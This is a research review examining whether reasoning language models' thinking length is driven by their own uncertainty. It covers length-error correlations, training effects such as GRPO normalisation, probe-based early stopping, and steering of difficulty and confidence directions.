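Even if a model has no estimate of its own uncertainty, its wrong answers to a fixed prompt can be longer on average than its right ones. Suppose a problem has a 20-step method and a 60-step method, and the model picks one at random. It writes 50 tokens per step and gets each step right with probability 0.99. The short method succeeds 82% of the time and the long one 55%. Right answers then average about 1,800 tokens and wrong ones about 2,430, because the longer method has more steps that can go wrong.

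An early error can also make a trace longer. A sign error in a calculation may produce awkward fractions that take more tokens to work through, or a contradiction that the model detects and tries to fix. In the second case, the error lengthens the trace by making the model uncertain, so the own-uncertainty account would correctly explain why the model continued, even though the cause was an arithmetic mistake. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong attempts can't distinguish these cases from one in which the model was uncertain from the start.

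Training can add a link between error and length that has nothing to do with doubt. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, divides each response's contribution to the update by the length of the response. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens is therefore penalised a quarter as much per token as one of 1,000, which encourages a model to fail at length. Devic and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another with a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. These were the average response lengths on TriviaQA, in characters:

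| Training method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 2,051 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 311 |

Devic and colleagues correctly emphasise that a gap remains without the division, but the average gap shrinks by about 85%. The gap between the medians barely changes, from 205 characters to 172. Wrong answers seem to be modestly longer in general, and the division seems to have added a few enormously long failures. Uncertainty might explain the general tendency, but not those failures.

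Devic and colleagues counted what they call forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's probabilities are usually spread over several possible next tokens. The number of these tokens in a trace closely tracked its length and predicted errors about as well as length did. They argue that length works as a signal largely because it reflects the number of forks. Althoubi found that the number of hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on the competition problems with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after he removed the part of the count that length could predict. He concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length.

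That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports. If doubt makes a model write "wait" and then check its work, the checking adds length. Removing everything length predicts would then also remove the effect of the doubt. The numbers would be the same if long traces simply contained more of every word, so this adjustment can't show whether doubt lengthens traces.

Wang compared the wording of successful and failed traces while controlling for length, item and model. On the ARC puzzles, failed traces had 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters, which suggests doubt. On Cortes, failed traces repeated themselves more, which looks more like looping than doubt. Doubt may lengthen some failed traces, but it probably doesn't explain the length of all of them.

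### Adding text while the answer stays the same

Researchers can also measure uncertainty directly instead of inferring it from errors, but many common measures depend on length by construction. One common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 each, and we add 900 predictable tokens with a surprisal of 0.02 each. Total surprisal rises from 50 to 68, which makes the longer response look less certain, but average surprisal drops from 0.5 to 0.068, which makes it look far more certain.

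Braun and colleagues demonstrated this in Gemma 4. They asked it 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. Then they filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and put the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model would still choose this answer. Measures that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with the amount of counting, while measures that average it fell towards the value for the counting alone. A correlation between thinking length and either kind of measure could therefore result solely from how the measure is calculated.

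Averages over whole natural traces have a related problem because they depend on how much of each trace belongs to the later, more predictable part. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the entropy of Qwen 2.5's next-token probabilities fell, on average, as its solutions to school word problems went on, whether those solutions were right or wrong.

Braun and colleagues built a measure that avoids adding or averaging by using the activations at a single point, the end-of-thinking token. They sorted words that express doubt or certainty into four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they found the direction in a middle layer's activations that would make the model more likely to produce it. They then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get one direction for each kind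 of uncertainty. The measure is how closely the activations at the end-of-thinking token line up with these four directions. It required no information about which answers were correct.

In the counting test, this measure changed modestly and then levelled off, so extra tokens alone do not seem to create much of this internal signal. If the signal were stronger after long natural traces, the content of those traces would be a more likely cause than their token count. The test covers only one model and very easy questions, such as the colour of snow, which counting would not be expected to make a model doubt. More meaningful text can have a larger effect. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing reasoning models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied and less accurate. Extra thinking can therefore cause uncertainty, whereas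 in the own-uncertainty account, uncertainty causes extra thinking.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether their signal merely tracks length. They multiplied the signal by the trace's average entropy to get a combined score, then compared right and wrong responses of similar length. The AUROC for length itself fell from 0.686 across all responses to 0.524, because little variation in length remained. The AUROC for the combined score fell only from 0.711 to 0.693. If the state this score measures were the only thing setting the length of a trace, responses of equal length would have equal scores, and the score could not separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

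This counts against the idea that one uncertainty signal sets thinking length precisely, but the signal may still have some influence. The internal measure comes from the end of the trace, so it records the uncertainty left after the model stopped and misses the uncertainty at earlier points where the model could have stopped but continued.

### From one prompt to many

Repeated sampling puts a ceiling on what prompt features can explain. For a set of prompts that a model answers many times each,

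variance of thinking length = variance of the prompts' average lengths + average variance within a prompt

Prompt features can account only for the first term on the right. If that term made up 80% of the total, even a perfect prediction from the prompt would miss the other 20%. The prompt alone therefore doesn't fix the length of each trace for any model that samples its tokens at random. The second term includes chance differences in method and phrasing as well as uncertainty.

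A relationship that holds within a prompt may also not hold between prompts, and it can even reverse. In Wang's data, people who solved an ARC puzzle took about 27% longer than people who failed the same puzzle. But the puzzles that people solved most often were the ones they finished fastest.

A reasoning model could combine two rules in this way, for example by starting a long trace whenever a question looks like a competition problem and extending the trace whenever a check fails. For any one prompt, its traces would then be longer when its answer was wrong than when it was right, as in *ShorterBetter*, and its uncertainty would cause that difference. But most of the difference in average trace length between a competition problem and a simple sum would still come from how the two prompts look.

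## Do models stop reasoning once they are confident?

Models often keep reasoning after they are confident. Several open-weight models keep writing long after they could have given their final answer, especially on easy questions, so they don't strictly stop as soon as they are confident. A model might still stop sooner when it is confident than when it isn't, but the evidence for that is thin.

### How to measure confidence partway through a trace

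Researchers usually measure a model's confidence partway through its reasoning by forcing an answer. They cut the trace at some point, such as after 500 tokens, append the end-of-thinking token and an opening such as "The final answer is", and let the model complete it. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer and its probability change. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives templates in which the trace contains only a sentence declaring the thinking finished, so they measure confidence before the model has done any reasoning.

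Most answers have several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would make long answers look uncertain. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) therefore uses the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its confidence is 0.88 using their geometric mean, instead of 0.68 using their product. Researchers can also sample several forced answers and count how many match the model's final answer. A third option is a probe on the activations, which doesn't interrupt the trace but needs training.

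Some of these methods measure whether the model has settled on an answer, and others estimate whether the answer is right. *ESTAR* (2026) calls a point in the trace safe to stop at if forcing the model to answer there gives the same answer as forcing it to answer at the end, even if that answer is wrong. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers estimates the chance that the answer is right. If a model settles immediately on a wrong answer, the first kind of measure should be high and the second low.

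### Two rules for stopping

If a model's own uncertainty controls how long it thinks, the simplest rule is to stop when its confidence passes a threshold. The alternative, expressed by Wang's formula, is to continue only while the expected gain in accuracy is large enough to justify the extra tokens. In the made-up cases below, the confidence threshold is 0.9, and the expected gain in accuracy must exceed 0.02 per 1,000 extra tokens.

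| Situation | Chance of being right now | After 1,000 more tokens | Threshold rule | Gain-against-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short sum, already checked | 0.97 | 0.975 | Stop | Stop |
| Halfway through a long multiplication | 0.05 | 0.60 | Continue | Continue |
| The name of an obscure mayor | 0.05 | 0.05 | Continue | Stop |
| A long calculation, finished but unchecked | 0.92 | 0.97 | Stop | Continue |

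A model is equally confident about the multiplication and the mayor question, but more thought would help only with the multiplication. To follow the second rule, it would need to estimate how much further thinking would help, as well as its current confidence.

An external rule that stops a model's reasoning when its answer stops changing can't distinguish a solved problem from a hopeless one. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses two thresholds, an upper one for stopping when the model is confident and a lower one for giving up. In one example, Qwen3-8B's confidence on an unsolvable competition problem fluctuated without ever reaching the upper threshold, and the lower one ended the trace.

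The two rules usually agree when confidence is high. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* reports that the expected gain from further reasoning falls sharply as confidence rises. This is partly because an answer with a 97% chance of being right can improve by at most three percentage points. When confidence is low, the average gain is large, but it combines cases like the multiplication with cases like the mayor.

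### Writing on after the answer has appeared

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how far into a response the correct answer first appears:

ratio = step where the correct answer first appears ÷ total number of steps

Three models each wrote many unnecessary steps in more than half of their responses to 500 competition problems. The models were Qwen3-8B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR, which is a further-trained version of that distilled model. In one example, a model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Chen and colleagues had already found the same behavior in QwQ-32B-Preview and R1.

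Some of this extra text may have been worth writing. Suppose a model's first candidate answer is right 90% of the time and a quick check catches most of the errors. The check is worthwhile, even though it will look redundant afterwards nine times out of ten. A ratio below 1 means that the model wrote more than it turned out to need, but the model may not have been confident when it kept writing.

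Huang and colleagues go further and argue that models "implicitly know" when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their evidence comes from running a search on 100 of the competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The search keeps several partial traces at once, favours those with the highest average log-probability per token, and ends when the end-of-thinking token becomes one of the leading candidates.

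| Method | Accuracy | Thinking length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search that scores only the next token | 79% | 1,712 |
| Search that scores the whole trace so far | 92% | 2,213 |

When the search scored the whole trace and kept more candidates, the end-of-thinking token consistently ranked first as soon as it appeared among the candidates. The model's own probabilities favoured stopping on those traces.

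However, the average log-probability measures how predictable the text is, and a model can write predictable text while unsure of its answer. The search also finds a different trace instead of ending the original one sooner, so the gain may come from better reasoning. The experiment shows that these models can produce shorter and more accurate traces than they usually do, but it is weaker evidence that they track when an answer is safe to give.

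The researchers then built a step-by-step version of the search, called SAGE, and used it to generate two of every eight responses during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's average response on the 500 problems shrank from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while the model's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. The same training without SAGE shortened the average response only to 4,470 tokens.

### Answers that are settled from the start

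Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. They tried to predict each model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from an unfinished trace. They used a probe, made the model answer early, and had a second language model read only the text. The probe combined activations from the whole trace so far, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.

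On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the beginning, but the second language model couldn't until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate in R1, but in GPT-OSS-120B the second language model lagged somewhat behind the other two.

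In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe gave the final choice a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. If R1 had stopped once the probability reached 90%, it would have written almost nothing on these questions. In one example, about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

A probe's confidence doesn't always mean that R1 is confident, because an outsider could also predict R1's choice when one option is obviously right. But the forced answers come from R1 itself, and they also settle early on MMLU.

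Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, examined how settling on an answer early relates to the quality of the reasoning. They made the model answer at eleven evenly spaced points in each trace and recorded how many of these answers matched its final one. Agreement that rose gradually had a high Spearman correlation with position in the trace, and they classified traces with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident.

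Prematurely confident traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had more logical flaws than other traces, as judged by a separate model. On commonsense questions, they averaged 0.47 flaws per trace, compared with 0.17 for the others, but on three harder sets they had only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many. In one trace, the reasoning supported option D, but the final answer was A. When forced to answer early, the model had chosen A at least 92% of the time from the start, so it had settled early on an answer that its own reasoning contradicted.

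The classification can label a trace prematurely confident before the model has settled on an answer. If forced answers changed at random until the last point, the correlation would average about 0.25, and the trace would receive that label. A second measure agreed with the classification in more than 87% of cases, which suggests that such errors are not the main source of the result.

Gai and colleagues also report that premature confidence increases with difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found early settling mostly on easier questions. The conflict may come from how Gai and colleagues measured it. Their evidence on difficulty comes from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. There they compared forced answers with the correct answer instead of the model's own, and calculated

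score = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆,

where c₁ to c₆ are the shares of correct forced answers at six points. A higher score is supposed to mean more premature confidence. If the share rises steadily from 0 to 1, the score is −0.70, but a model that never finds the answer scores 0. The model scored −0.276 on an easier version of the task, where it was right 79.2% of the time, and −0.018 on a harder one, where it was right 19.1% of the time. Failure alone could produce much of that difference.

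Settling early can still be harmful. Adding this score to the training as a penalty raised accuracy on the harder version from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of that gain came from giving failed attempts credit for correct forced answers along the way. When the penalty applied only to successful attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points.

The evidence on model size is more consistent. Gai and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models settled earlier on chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning. Boppana and colleagues found that the final MMLU answer was readable earlier in the full R1 than in its smaller distilled versions. Each study gave every model the same questions, so the difference must come from the models, probably from how much they know. But these results concern when a model settles on an answer, not how long it writes.

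### A signal can be available without being used

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a reasoning trace was correct. They split the traces at phrases such as "wait" and "another way", had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each part, and trained a small neural network on the reasoning model's activations at the end of the part. Across six open-weight reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs above 0.7, and in many cases a linear probe was enough.

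They then gave competition problems to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and stopped it as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 88.6% | – |
| Probe confidence of 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe confidence of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

A rule that stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about 82.5% accurate, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold of 0.8 at a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore helped identify which answers were safe to accept.

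Larger savings reduced accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when their probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU or 80% on GPQA-Diamond, which saved 68% and 50% of tokens and retained 97% of the original performance, so an accuracy of 90% would fall to about 87%. (The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30% at similar accuracy.) One of their examples shows how stopping early can cause errors. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only in Python 2. R1 went on to write that the question specified Python 3 and corrected its answer.

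These probes learned from labelled examples, so they may extract information that the model's own stopping rule cannot easily use. Other methods need only the model's probabilities. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) ends the reasoning once the model is certain enough of an answer it is made to give partway through, and *ThinkBrake* (2025) ends it when the end-of-thinking token is almost as probable as the most probable token.

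If a model already stopped when its confidence passed a suitable threshold, applying the same threshold from outside would save nothing. The savings therefore show that the confidence signal exists and that the model's default stopping rule doesn't fully use it. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion, and it is well supported for the model they tested, though the default rule may still use confidence partly.

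Suppose two hypothetical models can stop after each candidate answer. Model A stops with probability 0.3, however confident it is. Model B stops with probability 0.1 when unsure and 0.5 when confident. After the first confident answer, A writes another 2.3 candidates on average, and B writes one more if it stays confident. Early exit would save tokens on both models, but only B's thinking length depends on its confidence. Token savings therefore can't distinguish the two, and researchers need to measure how often a model stops at each level of confidence.

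There are some signs that a model's confidence partly affects how long it reasons. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in R1's MMLU traces where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Each of these events tends to add text, so confidence may shorten a trace by making them rarer. But the two groups of traces come from different questions, and the events are too rare to account for most of the length.

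The result is also weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. If all the traces were equally long, about a quarter of the events would have come from the consistently confident ones. The events also did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence. In R1, reconsiderations tended to follow such changes on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B they tended to precede them.

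Two training studies give further hints. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* reports that training a model to predict its own confidence, without teaching it when to stop, made its reasoning more efficient. This would make sense if the model can use its confidence to decide when to stop, but the training could also have changed other behavior. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown. Disabling as few as three of its attention heads, which carry information between tokens, stopped it from verifying its answers, so the model relied on an internal check, at least in that narrow task.

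### How long would be long enough?

If a model stopped reasoning when the expected gain no longer justified the extra tokens, it would use most of its tokens on questions where they make a difference. *To Think or Not to Think* found that, for Qwen3 models, these are mainly the questions a model solves only some of the time, though the finding came from responses that happened to differ in length.

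The paper's training experiment is a better test of whether the extra tokens helped. The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for length. Thinking length fell at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved on many questions that the model had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. Part of the original thinking had apparently hurt accuracy on those questions. The same reward worked on Qwen3-4B at first, but the model's average response length later rose again, mostly because its wrong responses grew longer.

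The best length also depends on the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, used Qwen2.5 models with no special reasoning training to generate 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at about 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but at only 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. In a test of the smallest model on 100 problems, the best length tended to be longer for problems it failed more often.

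They explain this with a simple model of error. If a solution has N steps, then

chance of success = [(1 − chance of setting up a step wrongly) × (1 − chance of working it out wrongly)]^N

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds more chances for error. A stronger model can do more in one step, so it needs fewer steps. In a test on small transformers trained to add 25 numbers, solutions with 5 steps were right 96% of the time, compared with 89% for 12 steps and 68% for 24. Reinforcement learning moved the model towards 5 steps.

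So no single rule based on the prompt could give the best reasoning length for every model. But training can fit such a rule to one model, as it may have done here, without that model estimating its chance of error while it answers.

### What changes inside a longer trace

A model might do the same kind of computation for longer on a hard problem, or it might compute differently. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path. They compared six reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic. Difficulty came from the success rates of 32 language models, so it measures neither human difficulty nor any one model's own chance of success. Their main measure was

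directness = distance from first point to last ÷ total length of the path

Longer paths tend to have lower directness simply because they are longer. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walk of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.1 and one of 10,000 steps about 0.01. Harder problems produce longer traces, so their paths look less direct even if nothing else about the computation has changed.

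Gjølbye and colleagues therefore subtracted the directness that trace length alone would predict. This changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems from −0.73 to +0.41, while the comparison models ended near zero. The two groups differed little in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and hardly at all in logic (+0.26 and +0.24). Reasoning training thus seems to change how models work on harder programming problems, with little sign of such a change in mathematics or logic. In the four models distilled from R1, the effect on programming problems was accompanied by more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty in the text.

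The correction removes whatever part of directness goes with length, so what remains can't explain why one trace is longer than another. The researchers also shifted activations along a direction associated with difficulty, but larger shifts did not produce correspondingly larger changes in the path.

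## What happens when confidence or difficulty signals inside the model are altered?

Pushing a model's activations towards "harder problem" usually makes it think longer, and pushing them towards "more confident" usually makes it think less. But a vector labelled "difficulty" or "confidence" usually carries other information too, and the model may not normally use that signal to decide when to stop, even if altering it changes thinking length.

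### Predicting thinking length before the first token

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning models set the length of a trace in advance. They studied four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B. The models answered MATH problems, which people have sorted into five difficulty levels. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the token that opens the trace, then trained a linear probe on 90% of the problems to predict thinking length from those activations.

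On the remaining problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across the models. The highest was 0.84, which corresponds to about 70% of the variation in length. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to think before they start.

The probe would give the same result even if the model had no plan, because the activations also carry features of the prompt that predict length. Sheng and colleagues report no baseline that predicts length from the text alone, so we can't tell how much the activations add. Such a baseline might be hard to beat, since word frequencies alone predicted difficulty for humans quite well in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study.

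In a second test, the researchers altered 100 general questions with an attack designed to cause long traces, and the probe predicted longer traces for the altered versions. This test has the same gap, because the attack changes the prompt and a program that read only the text might also have detected the attack.

### Pushing the activations towards "harder"

To find out whether the information affects length, Sheng and colleagues calculated a vector for each of the four higher difficulty levels:

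vector for level i = mean activation (level i) − mean activation (level 1)

All four vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because each vector is a difference from the same level-1 mean. Even if the five means were unrelated points at equal distances from one another, the vectors would have a similarity of 0.5, though that is far below 0.99. The vectors also got longer as the level rose, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote.

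They then averaged the four vectors and added the result to the activations at every layer and every token:

new activation = old activation + λ × average vector

On mathematics problems, a negative λ shortened the traces and a positive λ generally lengthened them, while the final answers stayed about the same length. The vector also worked outside mathematics. The table shows thinking length and accuracy on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

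| Model | λ = −0.2 | No steering | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

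This transfer counts against the idea that the vector encodes only mathematical vocabulary, which would hardly affect a question about biology.

The table also shows signs that the push damaged some models. At λ = −0.2, three models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They presumably often failed to give a usable answer, so the push did more than make them stop early. In the 14-billion-parameter model, pushing in either direction shortened the trace. The study has no control with random vectors of the same size, so we don't know how much any large disturbance would have changed length. But disturbance alone can't explain most of the results, because opposite pushes had opposite effects in the other three models.

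### How the push reaches the end of the trace

A model calculates each token's probability from a raw score called a logit. A negative λ raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and a positive λ lowered it. This logit changed much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response.

Sheng and colleagues then changed this logit directly by multiplying it by a constant. With a factor of 0.8, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 11,309 tokens and got nothing right. With a factor of 2, it ended its traces after 1,013 tokens but wrote another 5,795 tokens in its answers, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They think these failures suggest that the change in the logit results from a plan and doesn't cause it.

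Multiplying the logit does not imitate steering well, however. Doubling a logit makes the token more likely if the logit is positive and less likely if it is negative, so the same factor can have opposite effects at different points in a trace. A fairer comparison would add to the logit the amount by which steering had shifted it.

Steering may also shorten traces partly by changing their first word. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Without steering, it began with "Okay", solved the problem in several ways and used 2,253 tokens. With steering, it began with "First" and solved the problem once. Liu and colleagues had found that swapping these two openings was enough to change the length of the rest of the trace in smaller distilled models. Consistent with this, steering with λ = −0.2 lowered the logit of "Alright", another opening associated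 with long traces, by 0.20, but changed the logit of "Wait" by less than 10⁻⁸. The first word can't fully explain the effect, because steering also shortened a QwQ-32B trace that began with "Okay" both with and without steering.

### What the difficulty vector contains

Level-5 problems in MATH differ from level-1 problems in wording, human difficulty, required work and the model's own failure rate, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. If we treat activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction, then

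vector = (difference in feature 1 × direction 1) + (difference in feature 2 × direction 2) + …

with one term for every feature whose average differs between the two levels.

Suppose level-5 problems have, on average, 3 more units of "steps required" and 1 more unit of "likely to fail". Steering with λ = 0.2 then adds 0.6 units of the first and 0.2 units of the second. The trace gets longer even if only one of these features affects when the model stops, whichever one it is. Sheng and colleagues therefore have good evidence that something in the vector affects thinking length, but their experiment can't show which part. The vector's agreement with their length probe can't show this either, because every feature in the vector also predicts length.

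Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a difficulty direction. Pushing towards "easier" made the model's solutions shorter and more accurate, and pushing towards "harder" had the opposite effect. Sheng and colleagues found a similar effect on length, but in most of their models a moderate push towards "harder" slightly improved accuracy in mathematics.

The models differ in that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has no separate reasoning trace. Shifting its difficulty signal towards "easier" also made it write more computer code, and a short program can replace a long written calculation. So at least part of the shortening may come from a change of method rather than from stopping earlier.

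### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The evidence that models act on confidence is more detailed for a simpler decision, whether to answer a question at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions and required them to pick one of four options for each. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

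GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. To see what predicted this, the researchers fitted

log-odds of abstaining = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty + β₃ × retrieval score + embedding terms

The retrieval score measured how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and the embedding terms summarised the question's meaning. With all the predictors on a common scale, confidence had a coefficient of 0.99, about ten times as large as any other. The researchers measured confidence before giving the model the option to abstain, so that option can't have influenced the measurement.

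"Difficulty" here is measured by the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. The comparison therefore shows that confidence on a particular attempt predicted abstention better than the model's average success did, but it does not measure how hard people find the questions. The control for wording was also weak, because the embedding terms kept only 23% of the variation between questions. Although confidence was the best predictor, it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

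In another part of the study, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on the confidence it had shown earlier. If Hallie's description is right, an effort setting would work the same way, changing how certain the model has to be without changing its certainty.

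### Steering confidence, and what mediation analysis adds

To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, the one model whose activations they could change. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

They then subtracted the average activations on 25 low-margin questions from those on 25 high-margin questions. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on 500 new questions made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. The abstention rate was about 28% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

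The vector might have changed Gemma's confidence, or it might have changed how confident Gemma had to be before it answered. Mediation analysis tries to separate such routes by measuring a quantity on each one. Here X is the strength and direction of steering, and the two mediators are

M₁ = change in confidence in the best answer − change in confidence in abstaining

M₂ = change in the predicted chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence

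The researchers estimated how steering affects each mediator, and how the mediators affect abstention:

M₁ = a₁X + error

M₂ = a₂X + error

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The effect through confidence is a₁ × b₁, the effect through the decision rule is a₂ × b₂, and c′ is the remaining effect. A separate equation without the mediators gives the total effect, c.

| Route | Effect on log-odds | Share of total effect |
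|---|---|---|
| Through confidence (a₁b₁) | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the decision rule (a₂b₂) | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Remaining direct effect (c′) | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, from the separate equation (c) | −0.82 | 100% |

The three routes add up to 132% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that effects in this kind of regression don't add up exactly, because adding predictors changes the scale of the coefficients. The 67.1% figure is therefore useful for comparing the two measured routes, but it doesn't represent two-thirds of a fixed total.

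The definition of M₁ is a bigger problem. M₁ is the change in the margin, which is Gemma's confidence in its top answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. Any vector that changed whether Gemma abstained, for any reason, therefore had to change the margin.

For example, suppose Gemma gives its best answer to a question a probability of 0.37, the abstain option 0.25 and the other answers 0.38 in total. A vector that only doubled the weight of the abstain option would raise its probability to 0.40. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer's probability would fall to 0.30. M₁ would be about −0.22, and the analysis would attribute the switch to abstaining to lower confidence, although the vector had acted only on the abstain option.

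The real vector may partly reflect a tendency to abstain. The high-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 in the chosen answer and 0.12 in abstaining, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the low-margin ones. Confidence in abstaining accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference in margin, or 30%. The other 70% comes from confidence in the answer, and Gemma had answered all of these questions, so the vector probably carries more than a tendency to abstain. A vector made from the first round, which had no fifth option, would have been a cleaner test.

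It is also unclear how well the signal tracks Gemma's chance of error. Activations just before the answer predicted Gemma's confidence fairly well, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. A confidence signal that is often wrong can still affect a model's behavior, but that would not be enough to support the own-uncertainty account.

Abstaining is also a different decision from ending a reasoning trace. These models wrote a single digit without any reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to models that reason at length.

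### Steering confidence during a long trace

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and used a language model to help find every sentence in which a model proposed an answer. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it restated that answer about five to nine times before stopping.

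At each proposal, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They split the proposals at the median rating and calculated

confidence vector = mean activation (high rating) − mean activation (low rating)

The commitment vector, used for comparison, is the average activation at the last proposal in each trace minus the average at earlier proposals, so it contains information about when traces end. The confidence vector uses no such information, so any effect it has on stopping isn't built into its definition.

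Adding the confidence vector only at the last token of a proposal changed what the model wrote next. In Qwen3-32B, a push towards high confidence lowered the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 percentage points, and a push towards low confidence raised it by 42. The commitment vector had almost the same effects (−24 and +40 points) but hardly changed the model's stated confidence. The two vectors are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

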